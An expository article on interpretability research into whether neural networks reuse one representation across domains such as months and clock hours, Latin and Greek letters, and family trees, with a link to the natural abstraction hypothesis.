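# Cross-domain concept families in neural networks and the natural abstraction hypothesis

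## What does it mean for a network to use one concept in several domains?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units (the weights) until the outputs are good. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It learns about calendars, clocks, family trees and chemistry with one set of weights, and some of these subjects have the same structure. For example, January to March and one o'clock to three o'clock are both two steps along a cycle of twelve. A model could learn these two gaps separately, or it could learn "two steps on" once and use it for both.

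Researchers can, in principle, find out whether a network uses one concept in several domains, because they can read every number inside it while it runs. This work is called interpretability. It bears on a wider claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different learners would arrive at the same summaries of the world because of how the world is structured. But whether one network reuses a structure across domains is a different question from whether separate networks find the same structure.

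In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models both the calendar problem and the clock problem. One prompt gives the dates of a conference, 13 January to 13 March, and ends with an unfinished statement that this is the same length of time as from 13 May to ___. The correct continuation is July. If A, B and C are the three months as numbers, the gap is $\gamma = B - A$ and the answer is $C + \gamma$, both counted modulo 12 so that January follows December. The clock version uses the same arithmetic with hours instead of months. The prompt doesn't include the gap, so the model has to work it out from the first two dates. Something inside the model should therefore represent "two steps", and we can ask whether the model uses the same representation for the clock problem.

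### Looking inside a network

The representation of an input is the pattern of activity it produces in the network. When the input is the word "March", each layer produces a long list of numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that we can recover from the representation, such as which month the text mentions.

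Often a feature corresponds to a direction in that space. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses truthfulness as its example. Subtracting the average representation of several false statements from the average for similar true ones should give an arrow that leads from false to true. This works only if the feature lies along a straight line. Months instead lie on a loop, with January next to December and far from June.

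A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the representations of the first one apart. It rewrites each of them as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that every entry will stand for one recognisable thing. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with the abstracts of papers in astronomy and computer science. In one of their settings the autoencoder rebuilt a list of 1,536 numbers from just 16 entries out of a dictionary of 3,072. In symbols, the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = Wh + b$, where the columns of $W$ are the dictionary entries and $h$ holds the amount of each, all but 16 of them zero. (Usage varies here. *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, keeps the word "feature" for a single one of these numbers and "concept" for something people can describe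 in words.)

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a network's activity while it runs and watching how the output changes. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next picture of a toy car in a valley, and found that the car's position lay along a curve in the network's activity. Pushing the activity along this curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill in the predicted picture. Pushing it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled pictures along the way.

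Ablation removes a component of the activity to test whether the output depends on it. This is necessary because a network's activity can contain orderly patterns that the network doesn't use. In the conference prompts, the model's activity also varies in an orderly way with the gap between the second and third months, which is irrelevant to the answer, and Arora and colleagues could delete that component with hardly any effect. A transplant replaces a component of the activity in one domain with the corresponding component from another. Arora and colleagues also transplanted the gap component from clock prompts into calendar prompts, which largely preserved the calendar answers.

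### Concept families and feature families

A domain here is a set of things and the relations among them, such as the months of the year, a family tree, or a type of fluid flow. "Concept family" is a working term, not an established one, for representations or computations in one network that play the same role in two or more domains. The calendar gap and the clock gap may form one such family.

A concept family is different from a "feature family" in the sparse-autoencoder literature. O'Neill and colleagues define a feature family as a group of dictionary entries within one autoencoder, with a broad parent that is active often and several narrower children that are active less often. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) defines it more loosely, as several of the autoencoder's units that tend to activate together. Under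 both definitions, the members are related topics at different levels of detail, like galaxies and spiral galaxies. The members of a concept family need not be related topics. For example, neither the calendar gap nor the clock gap is broader than the other, and there is no reason to expect them to be active at the same time, since most sentences about March do not mention three o'clock.

### Analogy as a match between relations

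*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, gives a definition of "the same role" that is still useful. It describes a domain as a system of objects with attributes and relations. An attribute concerns one object (the sun is yellow), while a relation concerns two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). Drawing an analogy means pairing the objects of one domain with those of another, discarding their attributes and trying to keep their relations.

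Her main example compares the hydrogen atom with the solar system. The nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet. The analogy implies that the electron revolves around the nucleus and that the nucleus attracts it, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. Similarly, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something. The fact that both tend to be cylindrical adds nothing to the analogy.

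Some relations do not carry over. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet. These two relations have the same form, but listeners carry only the first over to the atom. Gentner explains this by systematicity, people's preference for relations that belong to an interlocking system. Distance, attraction, mass and orbit constrain one another through the law of gravitation, $F = G\,m_1 m_2 / R^2$, and the rule that each body accelerates in inverse proportion to its mass. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. Electrical attraction has the same form, with charges in place of masses, $F = k\,q_1 q_2 / R^2$, so the whole system carries over to the atom. Listeners drop the temperature relation because it is not part of this system.

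A stricter version of this idea is a structure-preserving mapping, which pairs the items of two domains so that every relation in one also holds between the paired items in the other. Months and clock hours have such a mapping if the relations are gaps along a cycle. One pairing matches January with one o'clock, February with two, and so on. Matching January with four o'clock and February with five works just as well, since $(B + k) - (A + k) = B - A$ for any shift $k$. The relations alone do not determine which hour belongs to which month, but all twelve shifts preserve the gaps, so the gap is a sensible thing to look for in both domains. Weekdays and months have no such pairing because there are seven weekdays and twelve months.

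### Three grades of sharing

People say "the model shares a concept across domains" about findings of quite different strength. It helps to separate these findings by how much the domains already have in common.

In the weakest sense of using one concept in several domains, a network handles the same thing in two surface forms. "Dog" and "chien" name the same animal, and nearly everything true of one is true of the other. Gentner would call this literal similarity, not analogy. Even here, sharing is a matter of degree. The AI company Anthropic reports that its Claude models have features shared across English, French and Chinese, but its paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a mixture of language-specific and language-independent circuits (a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task). The language-independent circuits were more prominent in Claude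 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that matter for the same arithmetic operations in symbols, computer code and word problems. It reports a compact core common to all three, with lower-ranked neurons increasingly specific to one format.

Months and hours are different things, but months are related to one another in the same way as hours, so the pair is a proper analogy. Both are also units of time, both appear in sentences about appointments, and English speakers use "between" and "from" with both. Gentner treats literal similarity and analogy as a continuum, on which months and hours are much closer together than suns and nuclei. Finding that a network uses one concept for months and hours is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that networks share concepts between subjects with no common vocabulary.

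A network can also apply the same computation to unrelated content. For example, a network that can add 36 and 59 in a column of figures might use the same machinery to complete a citation, when it has to work out the year of a journal's 59th volume from the year the journal began. Both tasks require addition, but they are not otherwise analogous in any interesting way.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The model uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock. When asked which month comes six months after August, it first computes 14 (8 + 6) and later converts that to February. These domains have in common that one can number their members and count forward from any of them. The neurons cannot be exploiting a match between the domains'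 structures, because seven weekdays, twelve months and twenty-four hours cannot be paired one to one.

This complicates the opening case. If calendar and clock look alike inside a model, it may be because the model represents steps around a cycle, or because it turns both into numbers and adds. The two studies do not settle which explanation is right, because Feucht and colleagues' questions state the gap, while Arora and colleagues' prompts require the model to infer it.

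Two domains can have similar structure without a network using the same circuit for both. Sentences and arithmetic expressions, for example, both nest (a clause within a clause, a bracket within a bracket), and some experiments on people suggest that the brain's processing of the two interacts. But *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) looked for a common circuit in five language models and found that the circuits for language and arithmetic were largely separate. This conclusion is tentative because the study used only one method for extracting circuits and only English prompts.

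### One network or several

The number of domains is one thing that varies between studies, and the number of networks is another. With the months and hours as the example, the combinations are these:

| | One network | Several networks |
|---|---|---|
| **One domain** | Do the months form a loop in this model? | Do the months form the same loop in models that different companies trained? |
| **Several domains** | Does this model use one representation of "two steps on" for months and for hours? | Does each model share "two steps on" between months and hours, and do they all share it in the same way? |

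Whether different networks represent a domain in the same way tells us little about whether any of them shares a concept across domains, and vice versa. Every language model could arrange the months in a loop and the hours in a loop, but place the two loops in unrelated directions. The networks would then match perfectly, but none would share anything between the two domains. Conversely, a single network might use one representation for both months and hours because of some accident of its size or training data, while other networks keep them separate. Two networks could also both share across domains but do it differently, one through a representation of cycles and the other through addition.

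The evidence is also uneven across comparisons. Arora and colleagues tested months in seven models from four families, but could compare months with hours in only two, both from the Llama family. They couldn't test hours in the other five because the method needs all prompts to have the same length, and those models split numbers into digits, so "12" takes more tokens than "1".

### Hinton's compost heap

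In an undated podcast interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says that large language models look for common structure because it is more efficient to encode things by what they have in common. He reports that when asked why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, GPT-4 answered that their scales of energy and time are very different, but that a hotter heap produces heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Hinton believes the model learned that both are chain reactions and uses this similarity to compress information into its weights. He expects it has done the same with hundreds of analogies that people have not noticed.

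In an earlier radio interview, On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton says that analogical reasoning comes easily to large networks. His example is a text ChatGPT wrote, in the style of the Declaration of Independence, about a sock that goes missing in the dryer. ChatGPT wrote that socks receive their inalienable rights from their manufacturer, putting the manufacturer in the place of God.

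If Hinton is right, networks have an advantage over people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* (2025) describes experiments in which people often failed to recall an analogous case that they demonstrably had in memory, and tended to recall superficially similar ones. Other researchers later disputed these findings.

The compost heap and sock examples are evidence about what a model writes, but the claim about compression concerns how the model stores what it has learned, and a model could produce a good answer with more than one kind of storage. GPT-4 might have a single representation of runaway growth that it uses for both compost and plutonium. It might equally have two separate representations and compare them when asked, or draw on a text in which a person had already made the comparison. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to ablate, steer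 or transplant the supposed shared representation, as the calendar studies do, but Hinton offers no such test.

Such tests can also mislead. Control experiments by Arora and colleagues suggest that word co-occurrence alone can produce the orderly pattern of gaps. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in untrained networks with random weights. The opposite error also happens. Goodfire found a smooth curve of words that rhyme or nearly rhyme, which a sparse autoencoder had split into about two dozen entries with labels such as "Corporate" in headings and words that begin with "Port". So when two domains look alike inside a network, the likeness may come from the world, the text, the training or the measurement.

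## Why would training produce structure shared between domains?

If a network answers questions about months and hours correctly, its training score is the same whether it uses one representation of "two steps later" for both or a separate one for each. So if networks do share structure between domains, something about how they learn must cause it. Hinton's explanation is that storing common structure once uses less of the network's capacity. But a small experiment from 2017, simple enough to work through by hand, suggests that the way weights change during learning can produce sharing even when the network has plenty of capacity.

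### Latin and Greek letters

Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017), in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, trained a tiny network to name the consonants that a given letter can follow. R can follow P and D (as in "draw") but not S, while L can follow P and S but not D. They gave the corresponding Greek letters the same pattern. The network has one input unit for each column of the table below and one output unit for each row. For each input, it should switch on the outputs marked 1 in that column.

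| | R | L | ρ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **S** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **π** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **δ** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **σ** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two alphabets have no inputs or outputs in common, so similar wording can't explain any sharing. They meet only in the hidden layer, the units between input and output. Matching R with ρ, L with λ, D with δ and so on is a structure-preserving mapping. (Matching R with λ and L with ρ works too, if D goes with σ and S with δ.)

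Suppose first that the network is linear, so that every unit is a weighted sum of the units before it. We can then use singular value decomposition to split the task into components, each of which pairs a pattern over the inputs with the pattern over the outputs that it produces. Apart from the average level of each output, this task has three components, which separate Latin from Greek, R from L, and ρ from λ. Earlier theory had shown that a linear network learns exactly these components.

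The R–L and ρ–λ components are not connected, and they cannot be in a linear network. Going from L to R must switch D on and S off without changing the Greek outputs, which is a change of $(0,1,-1,0,0,0)$. Going from λ to ρ requires a change of $(0,0,0,0,1,-1)$. If these two steps pointed the same way in the hidden layer, a linear network would change its outputs in the same direction for both, but the required changes are at right angles.

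Lampinen and colleagues then added one non-linearity, a rectifier on the outputs, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Now it doesn't matter what an unwanted output is before the rectifier, as long as it isn't positive. Most of the time the network settled on something like this:

| Before the rectifier | R | L | ρ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
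| **S** | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **π** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **δ** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **σ** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we replace every −1 with 0, we get the first table back. But the step from L to R is now $(0,1,-1,0,1,-1)$, the same as the step from λ to ρ. The network computes the same distinction in both alphabets at once, and keeps the values for the wrong alphabet low enough that the rectifier sets them to 0. Apart from the averages, two components are now enough, one for the alphabet and one for the letter within it.

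It's easy to check that two hidden units can do the whole job. Let $a$ be 1 for Latin letters and −1 for Greek ones, and let $b$ be 1 for R and ρ and −1 for L and λ. Then set

$$P = a,\quad D = \tfrac{a+b}{2},\quad S = \tfrac{a-b}{2},\quad \pi = -a,\quad \delta = \tfrac{b-a}{2},\quad \sigma = -\tfrac{a+b}{2}.$$

For ρ, with $a=-1$ and $b=1$, this gives 1 for π and δ and zero or less for everything else. This is correct, as are the results for the other three letters. The unit $b$ is a small example of a concept family, since it plays the same role in both alphabets.

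### How learning gets there

A network with only two hidden units has to share structure. But Lampinen and colleagues used a network with four, enough to learn each letter separately, and it still shared structure in about 75% of runs, so limited capacity can't explain the sharing in that case.

They explain the shared structure by the order in which the network learns. The weights start small and random, and the outputs start near zero. After about 75 passes through the data, the network gives the same outputs for every letter, each matching how often that output should be on (0.5 for P and π, 0.25 for the rest). By about pass 140 it has separated the alphabets but not the letters within them. It outputs $(1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0)$ for both R and L, and $(0, 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5)$ for both Greek letters. By about pass 400 it has solved the task.

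The analogy enters after pass 140. At that point the output for R is 0.5 too low on D and 0.5 too high on S, and the reverse holds for L. Training changes the weight from a hidden unit to output $k$ in proportion to the error at that output times the unit's activity $h$, added up over the examples $x$:

$$\Delta w_k \;\propto\; \sum_x \big(y_k(x) - \hat y_k(x)\big)\, h(x)$$

where $y_k$ is the correct output and $\hat y_k$ the actual one. Take a hidden unit that happens to have activity 1 for R and ρ and −1 for L and λ. R contributes $0.5 \times 1$ to the weight for D, and L contributes $(-0.5) \times (-1)$, which is again 0.5. The total is +1 for D and −1 for S. The Greek letters give +1 for δ and −1 for σ in the same way. So the unit ends up wired to both alphabets in the same pattern, although no example ever connected them.

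Real hidden units are less tidy than this one. Because the starting weights are random, almost every unit distinguishes the letters a little within both alphabets, and learning amplifies any match between the two distinctions. Learning pushes a unit that responds similarly to R and λ towards the other mapping.

Sharing introduces an error, because raising D for R now also raises δ for R, which should be zero. Early in training, sharing still reduces the total error. If the two outputs at 0.5 move to 0.6 and 0.4 while 0.1 spills over into the wrong alphabet, the squared error for each letter falls from 0.50 to 0.34. A linear network goes through this phase too, but removing the spillover later also removes the analogy. A network with the rectifier can keep the analogy by pushing the unwanted outputs below zero.

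The quarter of networks that did not share structure between domains differed from the others only in their random starting weights and the random order of the training examples. So in this task, training usually produces shared structure but does not guarantee it.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out a more general rule for linear networks. Their examples have two properties, which they call shape and colour, and they ask whether the direction from circle to square is the same among red things as among blue ones. They measure this by the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. Under some symmetry assumptions, the value at the end of training is

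$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ measures how strongly the inputs depend on the particular combination of shape and colour, relative to how strongly they depend on shape alone, and $\nu_y$ does the same for the correct outputs.

In the letter task, the alphabet corresponds to colour and the letter within it to shape. Both ratios are 1, since neither the inputs nor the outputs have anything in common across alphabets, and the formula gives $\alpha_\infty = 0$, which agrees with the linear case above. If the inputs overlapped enough to lower $\nu_x$ to ¼, $\alpha_\infty$ would be ⅓, even if the outputs still shared nothing. Months and hours have overlapping inputs, because people write about them in similar sentences. Yang and colleagues also find that networks with rectifiers in their hidden layers depend more on the inputs, and less on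 the required outputs, than linear networks do. In such networks, similar inputs could align two domains even when the task doesn't require it.

An older version of the idea that tasks shape representations comes from the neuroscientists Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi. In 2023 they reported that networks trained simultaneously on many classification tasks that depended on the same few latent variables tended to represent each variable the same way, whatever the values of the others.

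### Two family trees

The letter task is a simplified version of a task Hinton devised in 1986. He drew up an English and an Italian family tree of the same shape and trained a network on questions such as who Jennifer's father is (Andrew). Each tree supplies 52 such facts. The network learned to represent people in matching positions similarly, which let it answer some questions about facts left out of its training.

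Hinton's network, though, used the same input units for "father", "uncle" and the other relations in both families, which provided a clue that the families shared a structure. Lampinen and colleagues removed this clue by giving each family its own relation units, as if one tree used "uncle" and the other "zio". They also replaced Hinton's three hidden layers with a single layer of 12 units, and trained the network from 100 random starting points.

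The structure is too rich to judge by eye, so they used a permutation test. They split the first layer of each trained network into components and measured how closely each component's weights for one family resembled its weights for the matching inputs of the other family. They then shuffled the inputs 1,000 times and counted a component as shared only if the real match was closer than 95% of the shuffled ones. The median network had four shared components, and every network had at least one. If all the matches were due to chance, about 54% of the networks should have had no shared components.

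The trees also match if one of them is flipped left to right and men and women are swapped throughout, because every relation still has a counterpart. A network cannot distinguish this mapping from the intended one, and the test found shared components for both about equally often. Counting both mappings, the median number of shared components was six, and no network had fewer than three.

This is stronger evidence for sharing than the letter task gives, since every network showed it. But many of these networks seem to contain parts of both mappings at once, so there may not be a single Italian who corresponds to Jennifer. Lampinen and colleagues also analyzed only the weights and did not ablate the shared components, so it is unclear how much the networks' answers depend on them.

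### Analogy in a transformer

Language models today are transformers, a type of network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols). Each token starts as a learned list of numbers called its embedding, and a mechanism called attention moves information between token positions. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an invented task to see when they learn an analogy between two domains.

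The task starts with a set of entities $\mathcal{E}_1$. For every ordered pair of them, Minegishi and colleagues draw a relation label at random, with the restriction that no entity has two outgoing relations with the same label. A second set $\mathcal{E}_2$ is a copy. A function $\mathcal{F}$ pairs each entity in $\mathcal{E}_1$ with one in $\mathcal{E}_2$, and the copy has the same labels in the same places. If $r(x, y)$ is the label on the relation from $x$ to $y$, then

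$$r(x, y) = r\big(\mathcal{F}(x), \mathcal{F}(y)\big).$$

The mapping between the two sets of entities preserves structure by construction, and Minegishi and colleagues call it a functor, a term from category theory. The transformer trains on three kinds of fact. An atomic fact gives an entity, a relation and the entity it leads to. A compositional fact chains two relations, as when someone's mother's father is their grandfather. An analogical fact gives an entity, a special token $f$ and the entity's counterpart in the other set. The training data omits some compositional and analogical facts, and the transformer passes the analogy test if it can name an entity's counterpart when that pairing was not in the training data.

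The network first memorises the training facts, then learns to chain relations in combinations it has not seen, and only later gets the missing counterparts right.

Inside the network, the late stage begins with a change in the embeddings. Minegishi and colleagues tracked the total squared distance between counterparts,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding of entity $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 otherwise. This quantity dropped before performance on the analogy test rose. When they plotted the embeddings, the two sets had taken up matching arrangements, one displaced from the other. The network can then find a counterpart by adding a fixed arrow. Attention copies the entity's representation to the position of $f$, where it is added to the representation of $f$ itself, which gives $\mathcal{F}(x) \approx x + f$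 for an entity $x$. Consistent with this, the direction of $f$ came to agree with the direction from entities to their counterparts as the answers improved.

It is easy to stop this from happening:

- With only 100 different relation labels, the analogy never appeared. With 1,000 it appeared and was later lost, and the counterparts drifted apart again.
- Weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, made the analogy appear sooner at settings of 0.01 and 0.1. At 1.0 the network never learned it, though it could still chain relations.
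- Networks with embeddings of 64 numbers almost never learned it. Widths of 128 and 256 worked better, and 512 was harder again. Deeper networks also did worse at first, but Minegishi and colleagues traced this to the learning rate, and other settings restored high accuracy.
- When they withheld 90% of the analogical facts, the network did not work out the rest.

The task's default settings help explain the sensitivity to the number of labels. There are 20 entities, so each set has 90 ordered pairs, and the labels come from a stock of 10,000. Most labels that occur will therefore occur exactly once in each set, which is enough to identify which pair in $\mathcal{E}_2$ matches which pair in $\mathcal{E}_1$. Lampinen and colleagues removed this kind of clue from the family trees. The transformer result shows how a network can align two domains that share a vocabulary of relations, but it is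 not evidence that a transformer would do so without a shared vocabulary.

The default test is also small. Ten entities in each set make ten analogical facts, so withholding a tenth of them removes only one pair per run. The results are averages over three runs.

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same signs in Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. They described two small made-up categories in the prompt and asked for a counterpart. In the later layers, the representations of counterparts moved closer together, and the probability of the right answer rose at about the same point. They acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is mostly correlational in both the toy network and Gemma. They also report that the analogy steadily worsens as the two sets match less closely, which matters because few real domains match perfectly.

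### The order of training

A network trained on every fact needed for an analogy can still fail to make it if the facts arrive in the wrong order. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved this for a simplified transformer in *Feature Resemblance*. For example, the training data might state that a chair is for resting, a sofa is for resting, and a sofa is furniture. Whether the network then infers that a chair is furniture depends on the order in which it learned these facts.

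If a network is trained at the same time on the statements that chairs are for resting, sofas are for resting, and sofas are furniture, it will infer that chairs are furniture. The representations of chair and sofa become almost parallel because both have to lead to "resting", so whatever the network learns about sofas also applies to chairs. The network also makes this inference if it learns the two statements about resting first and the one about furniture later. But if it first learns that chairs are for resting and sofas are furniture, and only afterwards that sofas are for resting, the representations of chair and sofa stay nearly at right angles. The network then fits all the training data but does no better than guessing when tested on whether chairs are furniture.

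The proof makes the last result look more inevitable than it is, since it freezes the part of the network that could align chair and sofa after the first phase of training. But the experiments don't depend on this. When Xu and colleagues trained all of GPT-2, an early language model, on artificial data, it drew the analogy in 100% of cases when the similarity came first and in 0.7% when it came last. In pretrained models the gap is smaller but still large:

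| Success rate | All together | Similarity first | Similarity last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

Chairs and sofas are closer to what Gentner calls literal similarity than to an analogy between domains, because they resemble each other in purpose, not in how their parts relate. Still, the same mechanism could plausibly work for relations.

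Xu and colleagues also found that, in their setting, a network that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" does not conclude that A leads to C, because it represents B as an answer separately from B as a question. GPT-2 trained on such chains made this inference in 0% of cases, but in 99.7% when they added the statement that B is B. If a network can fail to connect two roles of a single symbol, we should not expect it to connect two subjects just because they have the same structure.

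### Does compression force sharing?

Hinton's argument implies that a network needs fewer components when domains share them. In the letter task, telling R from L takes one component. A network that stores each alphabet separately needs another such component for every further alphabet, whereas a network that shares structure can use the same one for all of them. The more domains have the structure in common, the more components sharing saves, and a network without room for separate copies would have to share or make mistakes.

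This argument is weakest in assuming that the network is short of room. Lampinen's four-unit networks had room to spare, and most of them shared structure anyway, so compression is not necessary for sharing. A language model has billions of weights, and a second copy of a twelve-step cycle would take up very few of them. The model also has much else to store, which may create some pressure against every duplicate, but that pressure need not be strong enough to merge any particular pair of domains.

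Limited capacity is also not enough to make networks share structure. The narrowest transformers in Minegishi and colleagues' experiments almost never managed analogy, though they should have been the best at it if limited capacity forced sharing. Strong weight decay, which also favours simple solutions in a sense, prevented the analogy entirely. A network under either pressure can lose the analogy, or some accuracy, before it learns the simpler shared solution.

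### One regularity in several pieces

The most direct evidence against the compression argument comes from neural networks that generate images. On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred images, including one of a skull, by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a screenful and letting the site produce variations on them. Each image was generated by a small neural network that took the coordinates of a point and returned its colour.

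In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a fresh network of the same layout to draw this skull. They used ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights in small steps that reduce the error. The two pictures look identical. The comparison is useful because every hidden unit also has a value at each point, so we can display each unit as its own picture.

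In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists to the end. Changing a single weight may open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but the image is still a skull. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and the two sides match only in the final output. Changing its weights distorts the picture in meaningless ways. The two halves of the face can be seen as two domains with a nearly perfect mapping between them, which the trained network learned separately.

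Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured, because it stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should vary independently affect one another. Order might exist without being visible in individual units, so they also examined combinations of units and changes to many weights at once, but they still found disorder.

Kumar and colleagues have much weaker evidence that language models are fractured. GPT-3 could add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three tries it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. GPT-4 gets both right, but they point out that it could have either one way of adding or several that all work now. We can't tell which from behaviour alone, nor whether GPT-3 had separate ways of adding, since a shared mechanism could fail on chickens because it received a bad input.

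They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by rough rules, such as that something near 40 plus something near 50 is around 92. These rules are inelegant, but Claude could still use the same ones in every subject. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues found neurons that serve both plain sums and calendar questions.

Training may favour sharing more in a language model than in the skull network, because the skull network was trained on a single picture, with one left half and one right half, whereas a language model is trained on addition in a vast number of settings. Kumar and colleagues grant that a network trained on many skulls might eventually learn a single representation of symmetry, but they leave that experiment to others. The letter task also shows that ordinary gradient descent can find shared structure from very little data. The skull and letter experiments differ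 in several ways, including the skull network's depth of a dozen layers, and it is not clear which difference explains their different outcomes.

Networks can also reorganise themselves late in training. In grokking, a network memorises its examples quickly, seems to learn nothing more for a long time and then begins to answer new cases correctly. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer learning division modulo 97 that fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to generalise. Highly regular patterns formed gradually in its hidden units during the apparent pause.

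Sheppard and colleagues then tried to speed this up. They added a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the first network's activity, and rewarded the first network for activity that is easy to rebuild. Given an image of a butterfly, the first network developed more symmetrical hidden units than ordinary training produces. On the division task, this method cut the number of steps before generalisation more than tenfold in networks with weight decay, and more than a hundredfold in networks without it. So gradient descent can reach regular representations, and a reward for compressibility helps. Because adding this reward made such a large difference, ordinary training seems to provide it only weakly, or after a long delay.

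Kumar and colleagues largely blame the order of learning. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, and every later image built on it. They argue that a language model is trained on calculus and arithmetic at the same time, and may develop a makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general one to reuse. This is speculation, and the results of Xu and colleagues suggest otherwise. Training on everything together produced aligned representations, and the only order that failed was the one with the similarity last. However, their cases are far simpler than calculus.

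A shared representation is also different from a compressed one. As Kumar and colleagues note, the shortest description of one skull need not keep the width of the mouth separate from the shape of the jaw, but someone drawing a different skull would need them separate. A concept that can be used in a new domain has to be separable from the old one, and compressing the existing data doesn't guarantee this.

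Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, add a reason to expect fracture. Among all the settings of a network's weights that fit a given set of data, they say, those that encode each regularity once are rare. That may be true, but training doesn't pick a solution at random from those that fit, and the weight update in the letter task shows it leaning towards an economical one. (Lehman and Stanley are also co-authors of both the skull and the butterfly work, so this line of research does not yet have much independent support.)

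They do have evidence that the difference between unified and fractured representations matters. They took networks of both kinds that fitted the same target and repeatedly retrained each one on part of its inputs, first towards a variation of the target and then back. The unified networks forgot much less about the other inputs, provided that the variation fitted the regularity they had learned and the change was not too large.

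One of Lehman and Stanley's targets was the V-shaped function $y = |x|$. A network can capture its symmetry with a single mechanism, so that changing one weight changes the slope on both sides. But if the training data only covers the interval from −1 to 1, a repeating zigzag fits equally well. The zigzag is also a unified solution, with different natural variations. Lehman and Stanley think that data nearly always allows several such solutions. If so, two networks could each store a regularity once but learn different regularities.

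## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis say about shared concepts?

If data nearly always allows several economical solutions, as Lehman and Stanley think, two networks could learn the same subject and end up with different concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, this mostly doesn't happen, because the structure of the world makes some summaries far more useful than others. John Wentworth, the AI alignment researcher who developed the hypothesis, divides it into three claims:

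1. The world abstracts well. For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything about it that matters far away.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. A wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.

A gas in a sealed box illustrates the first claim. Collisions between its enormous number of molecules soon scramble the details of their motion, and only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain predictable. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how the cat's hairs are moving, because noise wipes out their effects before they reach the mouse. A dog or a robot watching the same cat would have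 little use for the hairs' movements either, which is the intuition behind the third claim.

Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical. In 2021 he proposed testing them by simulating a system in detail, calculating which information about one region is still relevant far away, and checking whether the amount of information is small and whether people recognise it. He hoped to prove theorems about the third claim, but expected to need experiments to learn which theorems to aim for.

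The third claim is about separate learners, so it doesn't imply that any one of them shares concepts between domains. But the mathematics behind the hypothesis is more specific than these three claims and has some consequences for this kind of sharing.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts with a system divided into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

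The first is mediation. Once we know $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so that learning more about one tells us nothing more about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The second is redundancy, which means that each part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. There are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

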